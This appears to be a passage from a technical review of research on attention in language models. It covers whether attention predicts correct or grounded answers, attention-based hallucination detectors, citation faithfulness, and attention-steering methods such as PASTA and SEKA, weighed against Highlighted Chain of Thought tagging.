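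A high attention weight on a region doesn't show that the model read it correctly, although the title of that paper assumes that attending to a region means seeing what is in it. These errors could therefore come from misreading the evidence or from using it poorly. An experiment in *Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. Models were given text as images, and their wrong answers had almost as much attention on the evidence as their right ones. When the evidence was enlarged for Qwen3-VL-8B, 219 of 1,000 answers changed from wrong to right and 55 from right to wrong. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model had found the evidence but not fully used it. But larger print is also easier to read and takes up more of the image.

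*VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on long documents and found a similar gap, though it did not measure attention. Two Gemini 2.5 models often made mistakes even when they had every relevant page. In 87% of these errors, they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Averaging attention over a page or sentence could hide the difference between finding the right page and finding the right number on it.

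Other results do show less attention on the evidence in wrong answers. In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026), the regions relevant to a question accounted for 13.1% of the attention links between image patches for correct answers and 4.2% for incorrect ones. This measures how parts of the image attend to each other, not what the model attends to as it answers. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) measured attention on the evidence in a few selected heads, which predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.66. Only 29 of the answers were wrong, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.77. Attention on the evidence probably goes with correct answers in some tasks, but many wrong answers have it too.

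Irrelevant text can also make a correct answer less likely while getting little direct attention. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "Computers are useful" before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". This made the right answer less likely, even though the heads that normally read out the answer mostly gave the irrelevant words little attention. Blocking all direct attention from the last token to those words in the middle layers recovered little of the loss. Replacing the output of the same heads with their output from a prompt without the irrelevant sentence recovered 41% to 90%. Much of the interference must therefore have reached the last token indirectly.

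Kukreja and colleagues identified about ten heads per model whose support for the right answer weakened when they attended to irrelevant text. Blocking that attention recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. So attention in particular heads can matter a good deal, even when blocking attention across a whole range of layers has little effect.

### What a correlation says about one answer

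Even a strong correlation over thousands of trials leaves a lot of uncertainty about a single answer. In the model where Liu found the closest relationship, attention explained 58% of the variance in the loss. Knowing the attention therefore reduces the typical error in predicting the loss on one trial by only about 35% (1 − √0.42 ≈ 0.35).

When most answers are correct, a score with HeadEntropy's AUROC of 0.736 can flag more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff halfway between the two averages would flag about 7 of the 10 wrong answers, but also about 30 of the 90 right ones. A flagged answer would therefore still have about an 81% chance of being right. The score might help in deciding which answers to check, but it wouldn't show what went wrong in them.

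A correlation across different problems between attention on the evidence and correct answers can't show whether attending differently would have changed an answer. A hard problem can cause both scattered attention and a wrong answer, and then moving the attention may not help. In Liu's task, adding a rival code lowers attention on the evidence and also gives the model another answer to choose.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. *Look at Where You Think* did this for models that reason at length about images, using one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning for each question. In both correct and incorrect chains, attention on the evidence fell from 0.71 in the first tenth of the chain to 0.59 at the answer. The same comparison would be easy to run on tagged text by having a model answer each problem 20 times and measuring attention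 on the key facts each time. Even if attention on the facts were higher for correct answers, mistakes could be causing the difference, since a model that has already made a mistake may then attend to its own wrong result instead of the facts.

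## Whether attention on the source text goes with fewer hallucinations

Several hallucination detectors use only attention weights and do better than chance at spotting statements that a source text does not support, so attention and grounding must be related. But these detectors learn from labeled examples which heads to use, and for some heads they may treat more attention on the source as a sign of hallucination.

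### Attention on the source and on the answer so far

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared each head's attention on the prompt with its attention on the text the model had already written. For one head and one new token, their lookback ratio is

$$\frac{\bar a_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar a_{\text{prompt}} + \bar a_{\text{new}}}$$

where $\bar a_{\text{prompt}}$ is the mean attention weight on the prompt's tokens and $\bar a_{\text{new}}$ is the mean on the newly written ones. Because these are means per token, a low ratio doesn't imply that the head mostly attends to the model's own output. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.4 to 50 new tokens, the means are 0.0006 and 0.008, and the ratio is only 0.07.

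Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads, so each token it writes has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and gave the averages to a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each average by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is free of hallucinations.

The model summarized 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions to produce the training data. Each question came with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported parts. It found no hallucination in 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers. In a separate check, people agreed with its judgment on 68 of 70 summaries.

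The table compares AUROC scores for the classifier and for one that uses the model's internal states at layer 28. "Marked spans" are stretches of text whose boundaries came from GPT-4o's annotations, and the windows are any eight tokens in a row.

| Text to classify | Trained on | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | Questions | Questions | 0.912 | 0.914 |
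| | Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| | Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| | Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Eight-token windows | Questions | Questions | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| | Questions | Summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| | Summaries | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| | Summaries | Questions | 0.660 | 0.588 |

The windows are the more realistic test, since nobody knows where a hallucination begins while the model is still writing. On the windows, the lookback ratios transferred to a new task better than the internal states did, but their AUROC was only 0.66. The marked spans may also have been easier to classify for reasons unrelated to grounding. The supported spans included whole answers, whereas the unsupported ones could be a few words long, so the two groups probably differed in length and position.

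The middle layers were the most informative. When transferred between tasks, the classifier scored 0.812 and 0.782 on marked spans using only layers 13 to 16, compared with 0.664 and 0.714 using only the last four layers. This is another reason to measure attention on tags in more than the final layer, which is the only layer Nguyen and colleagues used.

The tagged facts are in the model's own copy of the question, so the lookback ratio would count attention on them as attention away from the source. A detector for answers with tagged text would have to treat the copied question as part of the source, provided the model copied it correctly.

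Chuang and colleagues also used their classifier to improve the model's output. The model wrote eight candidate continuations at a time, and they kept the one the classifier rated highest. On another set of news articles, the share of summaries without hallucinations rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The method selects among texts the model can already write and doesn't change how the model attends to the source, so the result doesn't show that attending more to the source would have prevented the errors.

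### Heads with negative coefficients

The classifier can give a head a negative coefficient, so that more attention on the source counts as a sign of hallucination. To find out how much such heads mattered, Chuang and colleagues trained new classifiers on subsets of the heads. When trained on questions and tested on marked spans in summaries, the classifier with all heads scored 0.853. Classifiers with only 100 heads scored 0.754 using those with the most positive coefficients, 0.744 using the most negative, and 0.828 using the largest of either sign.

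They suggest that the positive heads tie the text to the source, while the negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written. If so, directing every head towards the source could do harm. A model that doesn't attend to its own earlier reasoning would probably do badly on problems with several steps.

A negative coefficient does not prove this, however, because the heads' ratios are correlated and a linear classifier can use one head to correct another. For example, one head's ratio might rise with grounding but fall as the answer gets longer, while a second head's ratio depends only on length, also falling as the answer gets longer. Subtracting the second ratio from the first leaves a cleaner measure of grounding. The second head then gets a negative coefficient, even though its attention is unrelated to hallucination.

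Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used a simpler check in *AggTruth*. They added up each head's attention on the source passage separately, leaving out the instructions and the question. For most of the datasets and the four models they tested, this attention was significantly higher in supported text than in hallucinated text. On some datasets, this was true of nearly every head.

This is the most direct evidence that attention on a source goes with fewer hallucinations. But attention on the passage falls as the answer grows, because there are more new tokens to attend to. If hallucinations tend to come late in an answer, they will coincide with low attention on the passage even if neither affects the other.

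### New tasks, new models and other kinds of hallucination

Matys and colleagues also retrained the lookback classifier on their own data, using eight-token windows from Llama-2-7B. After training on summaries, it scored 0.52 on two sets of questions, which is close to guessing. A classifier that used total attention on the passage scored 0.72 and 0.66 on the same sets.

In the other direction, from questions to summaries, the lookback classifier scored 0.64 and 0.68, and theirs scored 0.67 and 0.71. But they reported the best of several ways of selecting heads, judged across test sets that included these two. With all the heads, their classifier scored 0.58 and 0.70, so its advantage in this direction is doubtful.

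Moving a detector to a different model is harder still. Chuang and colleagues transferred theirs from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 to the closely related 13-billion-parameter version, which required fitting a linear map between the two models' attention heads. On marked spans from a new task, the transferred detector scored 0.735 and 0.782, compared with about 0.84 for classifiers trained on the larger model itself.

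In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared lookback ratios at the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04, so a head that signals hallucination in one model may do something unrelated in the other.

Their own detector, LEMON, treats the heads within a layer as interchangeable, so it can't rely on a head's position in the layer. They trained each method on five models and tested it on the sixth, repeating this so that each model was the test model once. The table gives mean AUROCs for three tasks that supply a source text.

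| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
| Probabilities of the generated tokens | 0.598 |
| LEMON with token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON with attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON with both | 0.694 |

So some of the signal in attention carries over to an unfamiliar model and adds information beyond the token probabilities. But extracting it requires a trained network, and the result is modest.

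The kind of hallucination also seems to matter. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested detectors on six models, separating intrinsic hallucinations (those the supplied text does not support) from extrinsic ones (failures of learned knowledge). Semantic entropy, the variation in meaning between samples, worked best for extrinsic hallucinations, while attention averaged over the input worked best for intrinsic ones. For example, on passages that contradict themselves, the attention method scored 0.722 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.469 for semantic entropy.

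That looks like strong support for measuring attention on the source, but the formula suggests otherwise. The method gives each token a confidence of

$$c_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1}$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability, $a_t$ is the attention measure and $\alpha$ is a number between 0.1 and 0.9. If $a_t$ is the mean weight on *m* input tokens, it can't exceed 1/*m*, because the weights add up to 1. For a passage of 500 tokens it is at most 0.002, so the attention term almost disappears.

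Averaging attention over all earlier tokens, including the model's own output, also gave an AUROC of 0.722. That average is nearly fixed by the length of the text, so it can hardly measure attention on the source. The method must have beaten perplexity, which uses the same token probabilities but scored 0.504, for some other reason, which may be the way the formula treats very unlikely tokens. Hajji and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ to maximize AUROC on the benchmarks they report, which inflates the scores somewhat.

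### Sinks and scattered attention

It is less clear whether concentrated attention is a good sign. Binkowski and colleagues associate hallucination with attention that gathers on sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention. For each head, their detector, SinkProbe, computes the average attention that every token receives from later positions. It then feeds the highest values, whichever tokens they belong to, into a linear classifier. SinkProbe was the best of seven attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, though usually by less than 2%. The tests counted an answer as a hallucination if it disagreed with a reference answer, so they did not specifically measure whether the source text supported the answer.

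Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, seem to have found the opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was more spread out in hallucinated answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, the spread hardly differed between hallucinated and other answers, but in most attention heads the tokens of hallucinated answers attended more to themselves.

Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions that the model answers from memory. SinkProbe scored 0.789, and Jalilifard and colleagues' main method scored 0.793.

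The findings are compatible, though, because a head can attend more to a sink and still spread the rest of its attention more widely. In an invented example, a head puts 0.5 of its attention on a sink and 0.5 on the key fact when the model writes a supported answer, which gives an entropy of 0.69. When the model hallucinates, the head puts 0.6 on the sink, none on the key fact, and divides the other 0.4 evenly among 20 irrelevant tokens. Entropy rises to 1.87 even though the sink gets more attention.

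SinkProbe can also work even if hallucinated answers don't have stronger sinks in general. Like the lookback classifier, it can use coefficients of either sign, so a strong sink in some heads may lower the predicted risk. Binkowski and colleagues argue that a sink in the prompt is not a reliable sign of grounding. The strongest sink in their data was almost always in the prompt, where the lookback ratio would count it as attention on the source.

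The scattered attention may be partly an effect of length. Jalilifard and colleagues' entropy feature treats all the weights in a head as one distribution, so its value includes a term of roughly log *T* for a text of *T* tokens. Doubling the length therefore adds about 0.69 even if every position is as focused as before. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer, their attention will look more scattered. Jalilifard and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't separate harmful bottlenecks from ordinary sinks or from gaps in the model's knowledge.

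Low entropy alone is therefore weak evidence of grounding, even if Ostmeier and colleagues are right that concentrated attention goes with correct answers on average. A better measure would exclude the sinks and rescale the remaining weights. In the invented example, this would give an entropy of 0 for the supported answer and 3.00 for the hallucinated one. The same correction would make the attention entropy of the small models trained to write tags more informative, especially if it also excluded the tags. Tags resemble the top sinks in Binkowski and colleagues' data, which were mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers.

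### Attending to the source but answering from memory

A model may attend to the right passage and still contradict it if its stored knowledge disagrees. With the leaflet that misdates a bridge, an attention head may copy "1932" while later layers favor 1931, the year the model learned in training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this failure in Llama-2-7B's responses to prompts that included documents, using a dataset in which people had marked the hallucinations.

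In one study, researchers selected the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention from each head for each generated token. They averaged the final-layer states of these tokens and measured how similar the average was to the generated token's state. The similarity was higher in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads.

This number overstates the role of attention, because the score also depends on what the model wrote. If the state of a made-up word is generally unlike the document's states, the similarity will be low whichever tokens a head selects. That could explain why nearly every head showed the difference, including many that probably do no copying.

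Sun and colleagues report that hallucinations came mainly from the model losing information that its attention heads had attended to, and less often from heads not attending to the source. They also measured how much each feed-forward block changed the model's provisional prediction of the next token. In the later layers, these changes were larger in hallucinated responses. They interpret this as stored knowledge overriding the documents, which is plausible, although feed-forward blocks do more than recall facts.

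To test for a causal effect, the researchers added noise to the attention scores of heads that copy text, and separately amplified the later feed-forward blocks. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to other heads and blocks did, so the copying heads contribute to grounded answers. But disrupting attention in truthful responses can't show that more attention would correct hallucinated ones. If the model loses the fact after attending to it, a tag could increase attention on the fact without changing the answer.

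### Citations that are correct but unused

The numbered tags in a Highlighted Chain of Thought answer work much like citations, so a reader may take them as proof that the model used the tagged facts.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, explain why that can be a mistake. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, but faithful only if the document also causally affected the statement. Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from its training and then found a document that agreed. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way.

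Changing the document so that it names another city would be more informative than deleting it. If the answer then changes to that city, the model must be using the document. Deleting the document would not fully settle the question, because a model that knows the capital would probably still answer "Berlin", even if it had taken the name from the document the first time.

This risk is lower for arithmetic problems, because a model usually can't know from memory that a problem mentions 144 cans unless it saw the problem in training. The more likely failure is that the model takes the number from the untagged question and adds a matching tag afterward. Both failures are possible for trivia and reading questions.

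In one example from *ProvenAI* (2026), the documents a model cited differed from those that influenced its output. The model answered a question about the nationalities of Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood from ten retrieved documents, and cited exactly the two that the dataset lists as evidence. When the researchers removed one document at a time, removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations, while one of the cited documents had little influence. This is a single example, and the test counted a change in the citations alone as influence, so it can't show how common such mismatches are. A method like ContextCite could measure that more reliably.

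*Citation Failure* (2025) reports that using attention to choose citations often worked better than having the model write them, especially for Llama models, but was less effective for Qwen models. Reasoning text in the context also interfered with the method, which matters for tagged answers because they include the model's written reasoning. The comparison measured only whether the chosen passages supported the answer, so even the better results don't establish that the model used those passages.

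Writing a citation may also be partly separate from working out the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced how a model comes to add a citation marker rather than end the sentence. This depended on many attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and small disturbances at many of them made citations much less likely. A model could add a numbered tag because the format requires one, whether or not it got the fact from the tagged text.

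## Whether shifting attention onto marked text changes the answer

Attention steering directly tests whether attention affects a model's answer by making the model attend more to a marked span of the prompt. The answer often changes, sometimes dramatically, but the result depends heavily on which attention heads the experimenter steers and on what the test counts as correct.

### Scaling down attention to everything else

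Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which later steering methods use as a baseline. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight on every token outside the marked span by a small number *α*, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If a head originally gives the span a share *s* of its attention, the new share is

$$s' = \frac{s}{s + \alpha(1-s)}$$

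When *α* is 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a head that gave the span 5% of its attention gives it 84% instead. Tokens within the span keep their relative weights.

Zhang and colleagues chose the heads by steering one at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks. They kept those that ranked high on every task, which left between 25 and 86 heads in LLaMA-7B.

In one task, CounterFact, the model reads an old fact and a new one that contradicts it. For example, a prompt describes Kevin Garnett as previously a professional basketball player and currently a professional baseball player, then ends with "Kevin Garnett is a professional". The experimenter marks the new fact, and the model passes if it gives "baseball" a higher probability than "basketball". LLaMA-7B passed 58.5% of the time without steering and 99.6% with PASTA. With PASTA, it still passed 98.8% of the time when the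 researchers chose the heads using only the other three tasks.

Another task asks for a person's occupation in JSON, a data format, and the marked span is the instruction. Steering selected heads with PASTA raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers in valid JSON from 60.0% to 96.6%, but steering all the heads did worse than not steering. Even with selected heads, shifting attention to the instruction could make answers less accurate. With GPT-J, an older model, PASTA raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered the share with the right occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%.

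### Editing the keys of marked tokens

PASTA changes the weights after the model has computed them, which rules out some of the fastest ways of running a transformer. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this with a method called SEKA, which edits the key vectors of the marked tokens before the model computes attention. In its simplest form, the edit is

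$$k' = k + g P k$$

where *P* picks out certain directions in the key vector and *g* sets how much to amplify them. To find these directions, Li and colleagues put either a relevant or an irrelevant question before the same short sentence and compared the keys of the answer words. They then steered only the heads whose keys changed most between the two questions. These were mainly in the middle and later layers, where others have found retrieval heads.

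The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B. In the biography task, the model names a person's occupation from a biography whose first sentence is marked. In the pronoun task, the model rewrites a text with "they" instead of "he" or "she", and the score combines the share of pronouns changed with the share of other words kept.

| Method | CounterFact | Biographies | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 45.00 | 79.84 | 90.52 |
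| Visible asterisks | 57.70 | 82.94 | 93.88 |
| PASTA | 97.16 | 89.58 | 94.64 |
| SEKA | 99.02 | 91.02 | 93.26 |
| Random directions, selected heads | 94.96 | 86.62 | 88.66 |
| Random directions, all heads | 86.12 | 71.76 | 36.95 |

Both steering methods more than doubled the CounterFact score, while marking text with asterisks added only about 13 points. But random directions in the selected heads produced 92% of SEKA's gain, so most of the effect on this task doesn't depend on using directions that represent relevance. One likely reason is that a random projection keeps, on average, a fixed fraction of the match between query and key, so adding it back increases any match score already positive.

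The choice of heads mattered much more for the pronoun task. Random directions scored 88.66 when applied to the selected heads, slightly below the unsteered model, but only 36.95 when applied to all heads. PASTA's scores also depended on the choice of heads. Li and colleagues tried three ways of choosing them and reported the best result for each task. For pronouns, the three scores were 94.64, 54.08 and 47.20, with the same marked words and formula each time. This strongly supports the view that only some heads matter, at least for steering.

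A better task score also doesn't prove that the model attended more to the marked text. With a positive gain *g*, SEKA raises a token's match score only if the amplified part of its key points the same way as the query. For Gemma3-12B on the pronoun task, the best gain was negative, which shrinks that part of the key, yet the task score still rose from 94.96 to 97.24. Li and colleagues show that attention on the marked span increased in one CounterFact example, but supporting a general claim would require measuring this for every task and model.

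### Visible markers are not the same as steering

In the steered runs, Li and colleagues used asterisks only to locate the marked words, and removed the asterisks before the model read the prompt. Highlighted Chain of Thought keeps its tags in the text, so the results for visible markers are a closer comparison, but they are much less consistent than the steered results.

On the pronoun task, visible asterisks did slightly better than SEKA with Qwen3-4B. With Gemma3-4B, they lowered the score from 35.25 to 32.45, while SEKA raised it to 81.11. Zhang and colleagues found a larger drop with LLaMA-7B. Asterisks around the instruction cut the share of valid JSON answers from 60.0% to 18.6%, and quotation marks cut it to 4.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models rarely see such markers in training, but that can't be the whole explanation, since quotation marks are common in ordinary text.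 The markers may have made the instruction look like a quotation or formatting.

Results were better for reading comprehension. In *It Is Not About What You Say*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) tested nine models with up to 13 billion parameters on questions about a supplied passage. They marked the question, the passage or both with asterisks, quotation marks, "mark" tags or "emphasize" tags, and also tried PASTA. The best method added only a few tokens to the prompt and improved accuracy by up to 36%. Marking the passage worked better than marking the question, and emphasis helped most with questions that the models couldn't answer from memory.

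This is encouraging for tags, but Shaier and colleagues marked whole passages or questions, not individual facts. The gains are also hard to interpret because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer word for word. In a sample of Llama-2's answers, this method counted 58.1% as correct, while a manual check found 82%. A marker that makes a model quote the passage more closely could therefore raise the score without improving the model's understanding.

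Besides changing the attention on the marked words, visible markers add tokens with their own internal states and may suggest a different kind of document. If a marker helps where PASTA does not, the cause may be something other than extra attention on those words.

### Following the text is not the same as being right

CounterFact counts an answer as correct when it follows the prompt, even if the prompt is false. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the prompt states that David Sainsbury used to work in London and then, in the marked sentence, that he currently used to work in Berlin. Gemma3-4B answered "London" without steering and "Berlin" with SEKA. "Berlin" counts as correct because it matches the marked sentence, but the dataset's creators made that claim up, so steering made the answer less factually accurate.

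The test is also unusually favorable to steering. The prompt contains two competing answers, the experimenter marks the right one, and the score compares only their first tokens. A model could pass even if it gave some third word a higher probability than either answer. A typical arithmetic problem doesn't contain competing versions of its facts, so extra attention to the marked text would help less.

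The biography task is closer to tagging a key fact, because the marked sentence states the occupation and the rest of the text may mislead the model. SEKA raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on this task by 11 points. But the experimenter chose which sentence to mark, whereas a model that writes its own tags has to find the key facts itself.

In *PRISM-Δ*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a steering method related to SEKA still helped when the marking was imperfect. Marking the correct sentence raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 79.80% to 92.38%. When a keyword search chose the text instead, it found only 58% of the correct span, but accuracy still reached 86.42%. Replacing 20% of the marked tokens with irrelevant ones gave 89.75%.

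Steering had smaller and less reliable effects on long documents. Li and colleagues gave the models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models often miss an answer in the middle of a long text, and applying SEKA to roughly the middle two-thirds of the passages helped them find it there more often. Steering all the passages, which gives a model no information about where to look, slightly worsened the problem in some cases.

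PASTA generally scored below the unsteered model in this test, whether the researchers marked the middle passages or all of them. Like masking all the irrelevant text, cutting attention outside the marked span to a hundredth may itself hurt performance. It also doesn't help the model distinguish the right passage from the other marked ones, because tokens within the span keep their relative weights.

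In Ge and colleagues' version of the test, SEKA raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 45.47% to 49.14%, and their own method raised it to 51.43%. The marked block contained the answer in five of the seven positions they tested, so these modest gains partly reflect a good choice of which text to mark.

### Changing what a token contributes

PRISM-Δ improves on SEKA's choice of directions by removing those shared by the relevant and irrelevant questions. It also gives every head a weight instead of switching heads on or off. These changes usually brought small gains over SEKA on the tests above. A second version, which also edits the value vectors of the marked tokens, is more informative for the debate about attention.

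When an experimenter changes both a token's attention weight *a* and its value vector *v*, its contribution to a head's output changes by

$$\Delta a\, v + a\, \Delta v + \Delta a\, \Delta v$$

The first term is the effect of more attention, the second is the effect of changing the information the token supplies, and the third appears only if both the attention and the information change. The table gives Ge and colleagues' results for each kind of edit.

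| Edit | Qwen3-4B, biographies | Gemma3-4B, pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.80 | 41.34 |
| Values only | 82.44 | 52.36 |
| Keys only | 92.38 | 89.08 |
| Keys and values | 92.36 | 90.16 |

Editing only the values raised one score by nearly 3 points and the other by 11, without changing the attention weights in that layer. An attention map of the layer would not show the edit, although the edit could change attention in later layers. This is direct evidence for the skeptics' point that an attention weight measures only part of a token's contribution.

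Editing the keys had a much larger effect than editing the values, so attention clearly can matter too. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the combined version edited keys more strongly than values on the biography task, with a gain of 0.40 for keys and 0.10 for values. Stronger value edits might have had a larger effect.

Adding value edits did not always help. On CounterFact, Gemma3-12B scored 98.86 with key edits alone and 93.40 with both. Ge and colleagues say their experiments don't explain the drop. The combined version also used a key gain of 3.00 instead of 1.10, and this change, rather than the value edits, may have caused the drop.

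Steering the keys also made the writing more repetitive. On the biography task, a measure of variety in word sequences fell from 4.638 to 3.681 with SEKA and to 4.134 with PRISM-Δ's key edits, but editing only the values left it almost unchanged at 4.666. A steered model can therefore choose the right occupation while writing worse text, which is a reason to check more than the final answer.

### When more attention does harm

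Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, offer a theory of when steering should help. They treat a prompt as a set of rules, some from an instruction and others from the rest of the text, which compete to determine the model's next step. Their method, InstABoost, adds a constant *B* to the match scores of the instruction's tokens in every head. In the theory, if *m* instruction rules and *k* other rules apply, each of the other rules has a weight proportional to

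$$\frac{1}{m e^B + k}$$

and each instruction rule has a weight $e^B$ times as large. Boosting therefore helps when the other text would override the instruction. It does harm when the model needs that text, because a rule whose weight falls too low no longer has any effect.

Although the theory concerns instructions, the same arithmetic shows how steering could go wrong with tagged facts. Suppose a math problem has five necessary numbers, each with 5% of a head's attention, and the model tags only four. Multiplying their unnormalized weights by 19, one of the strengths in Guardieiro and colleagues' tests, raises each to about 21% and lowers the fifth number to about 1%. The head now attends far more to the necessary numbers in total, but the model may miss the fifth.

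Guardieiro and colleagues found harm of this kind with SpotLight, an earlier method that increases attention on the instruction whenever that attention falls below a target share. They instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to sound sad and asked it to define art. It answered in a sad tone when the target was 0.2, but at 0.4 it wrote about being sad and did not answer the question.

InstABoost avoided most of this harm, but it did not improve question answering. The average score was 0.625 with either InstABoost or the plain instruction, 0.580 with SpotLight and 0.560 with PASTA. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.07, so none of these differences is clear. Tuning also weakens the evidence that InstABoost is safe, because the researchers chose its strength for each task and could pick a multiplier of 1, which leaves the model unchanged.

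InstABoost's results with other instructions were much better even though it steers every head, which seems to contradict the evidence that selecting heads is essential. But its boost is milder than PASTA's. If a head gives a span 5% of its attention, a multiplier of 19 raises that to 50%, compared with 84% for PASTA. Steering all heads may be safe only up to a certain strength, which probably depends on how much of the remaining text the task requires.

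### Steering against hallucination

*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) measured hallucination in longer answers, which none of these tests did. In its method, a classifier estimates the chance of hallucination as the model writes, from the share of attention each head gives the supplied text. If that chance is too high, a feedback controller adds a small amount to the text's match scores in up to 16 heads per layer, mostly those that already attend to it more than others do.

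The hallucination rate fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points in seven combinations of model and dataset, and the number of unsupported passages per 100 tokens fell by 11% to 22%. An AI model judged which passages were unsupported and agreed with people on 93% of a sample of 100. Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to showing that attending to the facts reduces hallucination.

The evidence that attention causes the improvement is still weak. Sahay and colleagues list steering random heads among their baselines but give no results for it, so some of the improvement could come from disturbing the model in almost any way. They also measured grounding partly by matching short word sequences with the source, which rewards verbatim copying.

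The intervention is also small. Under the listed settings, the controller divides a maximum total boost of 1.0 among the selected heads in a layer, so with 16 heads the average boost is at most 0.0625. A boost of that size would raise a head's attention to the source from 50% to about 51.6%. Small changes in many heads could add up, but a drop of several points in hallucinations from such slight steering needs confirmation. The method also directs attention to the whole source rather than to key facts, so it can't show that marking particular facts would help.

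### More attention without a gain

Dangal and Shakya's experiment with function words is the main evidence on the other side. They increased attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small models by adding a constant to these tokens' match scores in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, average attention on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%.

GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer distances, so the net effect was near zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than determining it.

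The experiment is a useful warning, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The Llama results come from only two random seeds per model, and all the models were small and had no chat training. The paper gives the effects in percentage points without clearly defining what they measure. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, but most of the cases with no benefit were at longer distances.

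The increase was also small compared with PASTA, which can multiply a span's share of attention many times over. One likely reason is that function words are so common that many of the boosted tokens were competing with each other for attention. The boost went to every head and to words that rarely state a key fact, so there was little reason to expect better answers. Still, the result contradicts the idea that more attention on a structural token is useful in itself, which is relevant to tags because they are also structural tokens.

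In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya found that adding commas to the text helped. They suggest this is because a new token gives the model another state in which to gather information, whereas steering only makes it attend more to existing states. A tag could help for the same reason. If so, the attention it draws would be a poor measure of its benefit.

### From steered attention to tags

The steering experiments show that a large enough increase in attention on a marked span, in the right heads, can change a model's answer. They don't show that a tag changes the answer in the same way. PASTA and SEKA direct attention to the marked words themselves, whereas the tags that Nguyen and colleagues measured drew attention to the tag tokens, and the facts inside the tags received slightly less attention than they did without tags. PASTA can also shift attention much further than tags appear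 to in those measurements.

A more relevant experiment would start with a prompt where tagging improves accuracy. The experimenter would then reduce attention on the tags to the level that neutral markers receive in a prompt without tags, and attention on the tagged facts to the level that the same words receive there. If most of the improvement disappeared, the extra attention was probably necessary for it. If the improvement remained, tagging must have helped in some other way.

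The reverse test would remove the tags and steer the model's attention toward the facts by only as much as tagging does. It should include a control that steers the same amount of attention toward unimportant words. If the test succeeded, it would show that a realistic increase in attention is enough to improve answers, but only the first test could show that the benefit of tagging depends on that increase.

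## Other reasons why tagging can improve answers

Besides adding tags, the model in Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT) repeats the question, decides which facts matter, writes a longer response and follows a stricter format. Any of these could improve its answers even if attention on the tags had no effect.

### How much of the gain comes from repetition

Nguyen and colleagues tested five prompts on four models, using up to 400 questions from each of six datasets. The table averages their results over models and datasets. The last column leaves out AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems on which the results were very erratic.

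| Prompt | All six datasets | Without AQUA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought (CoT) | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Repeated question, no tags | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Repeated question, tags only in the question | 83.2% | 83.5% |
| Repeated question, tags only in the answer | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| Repeated question, tags in both (HoT) | 85.6% | 84.7% |

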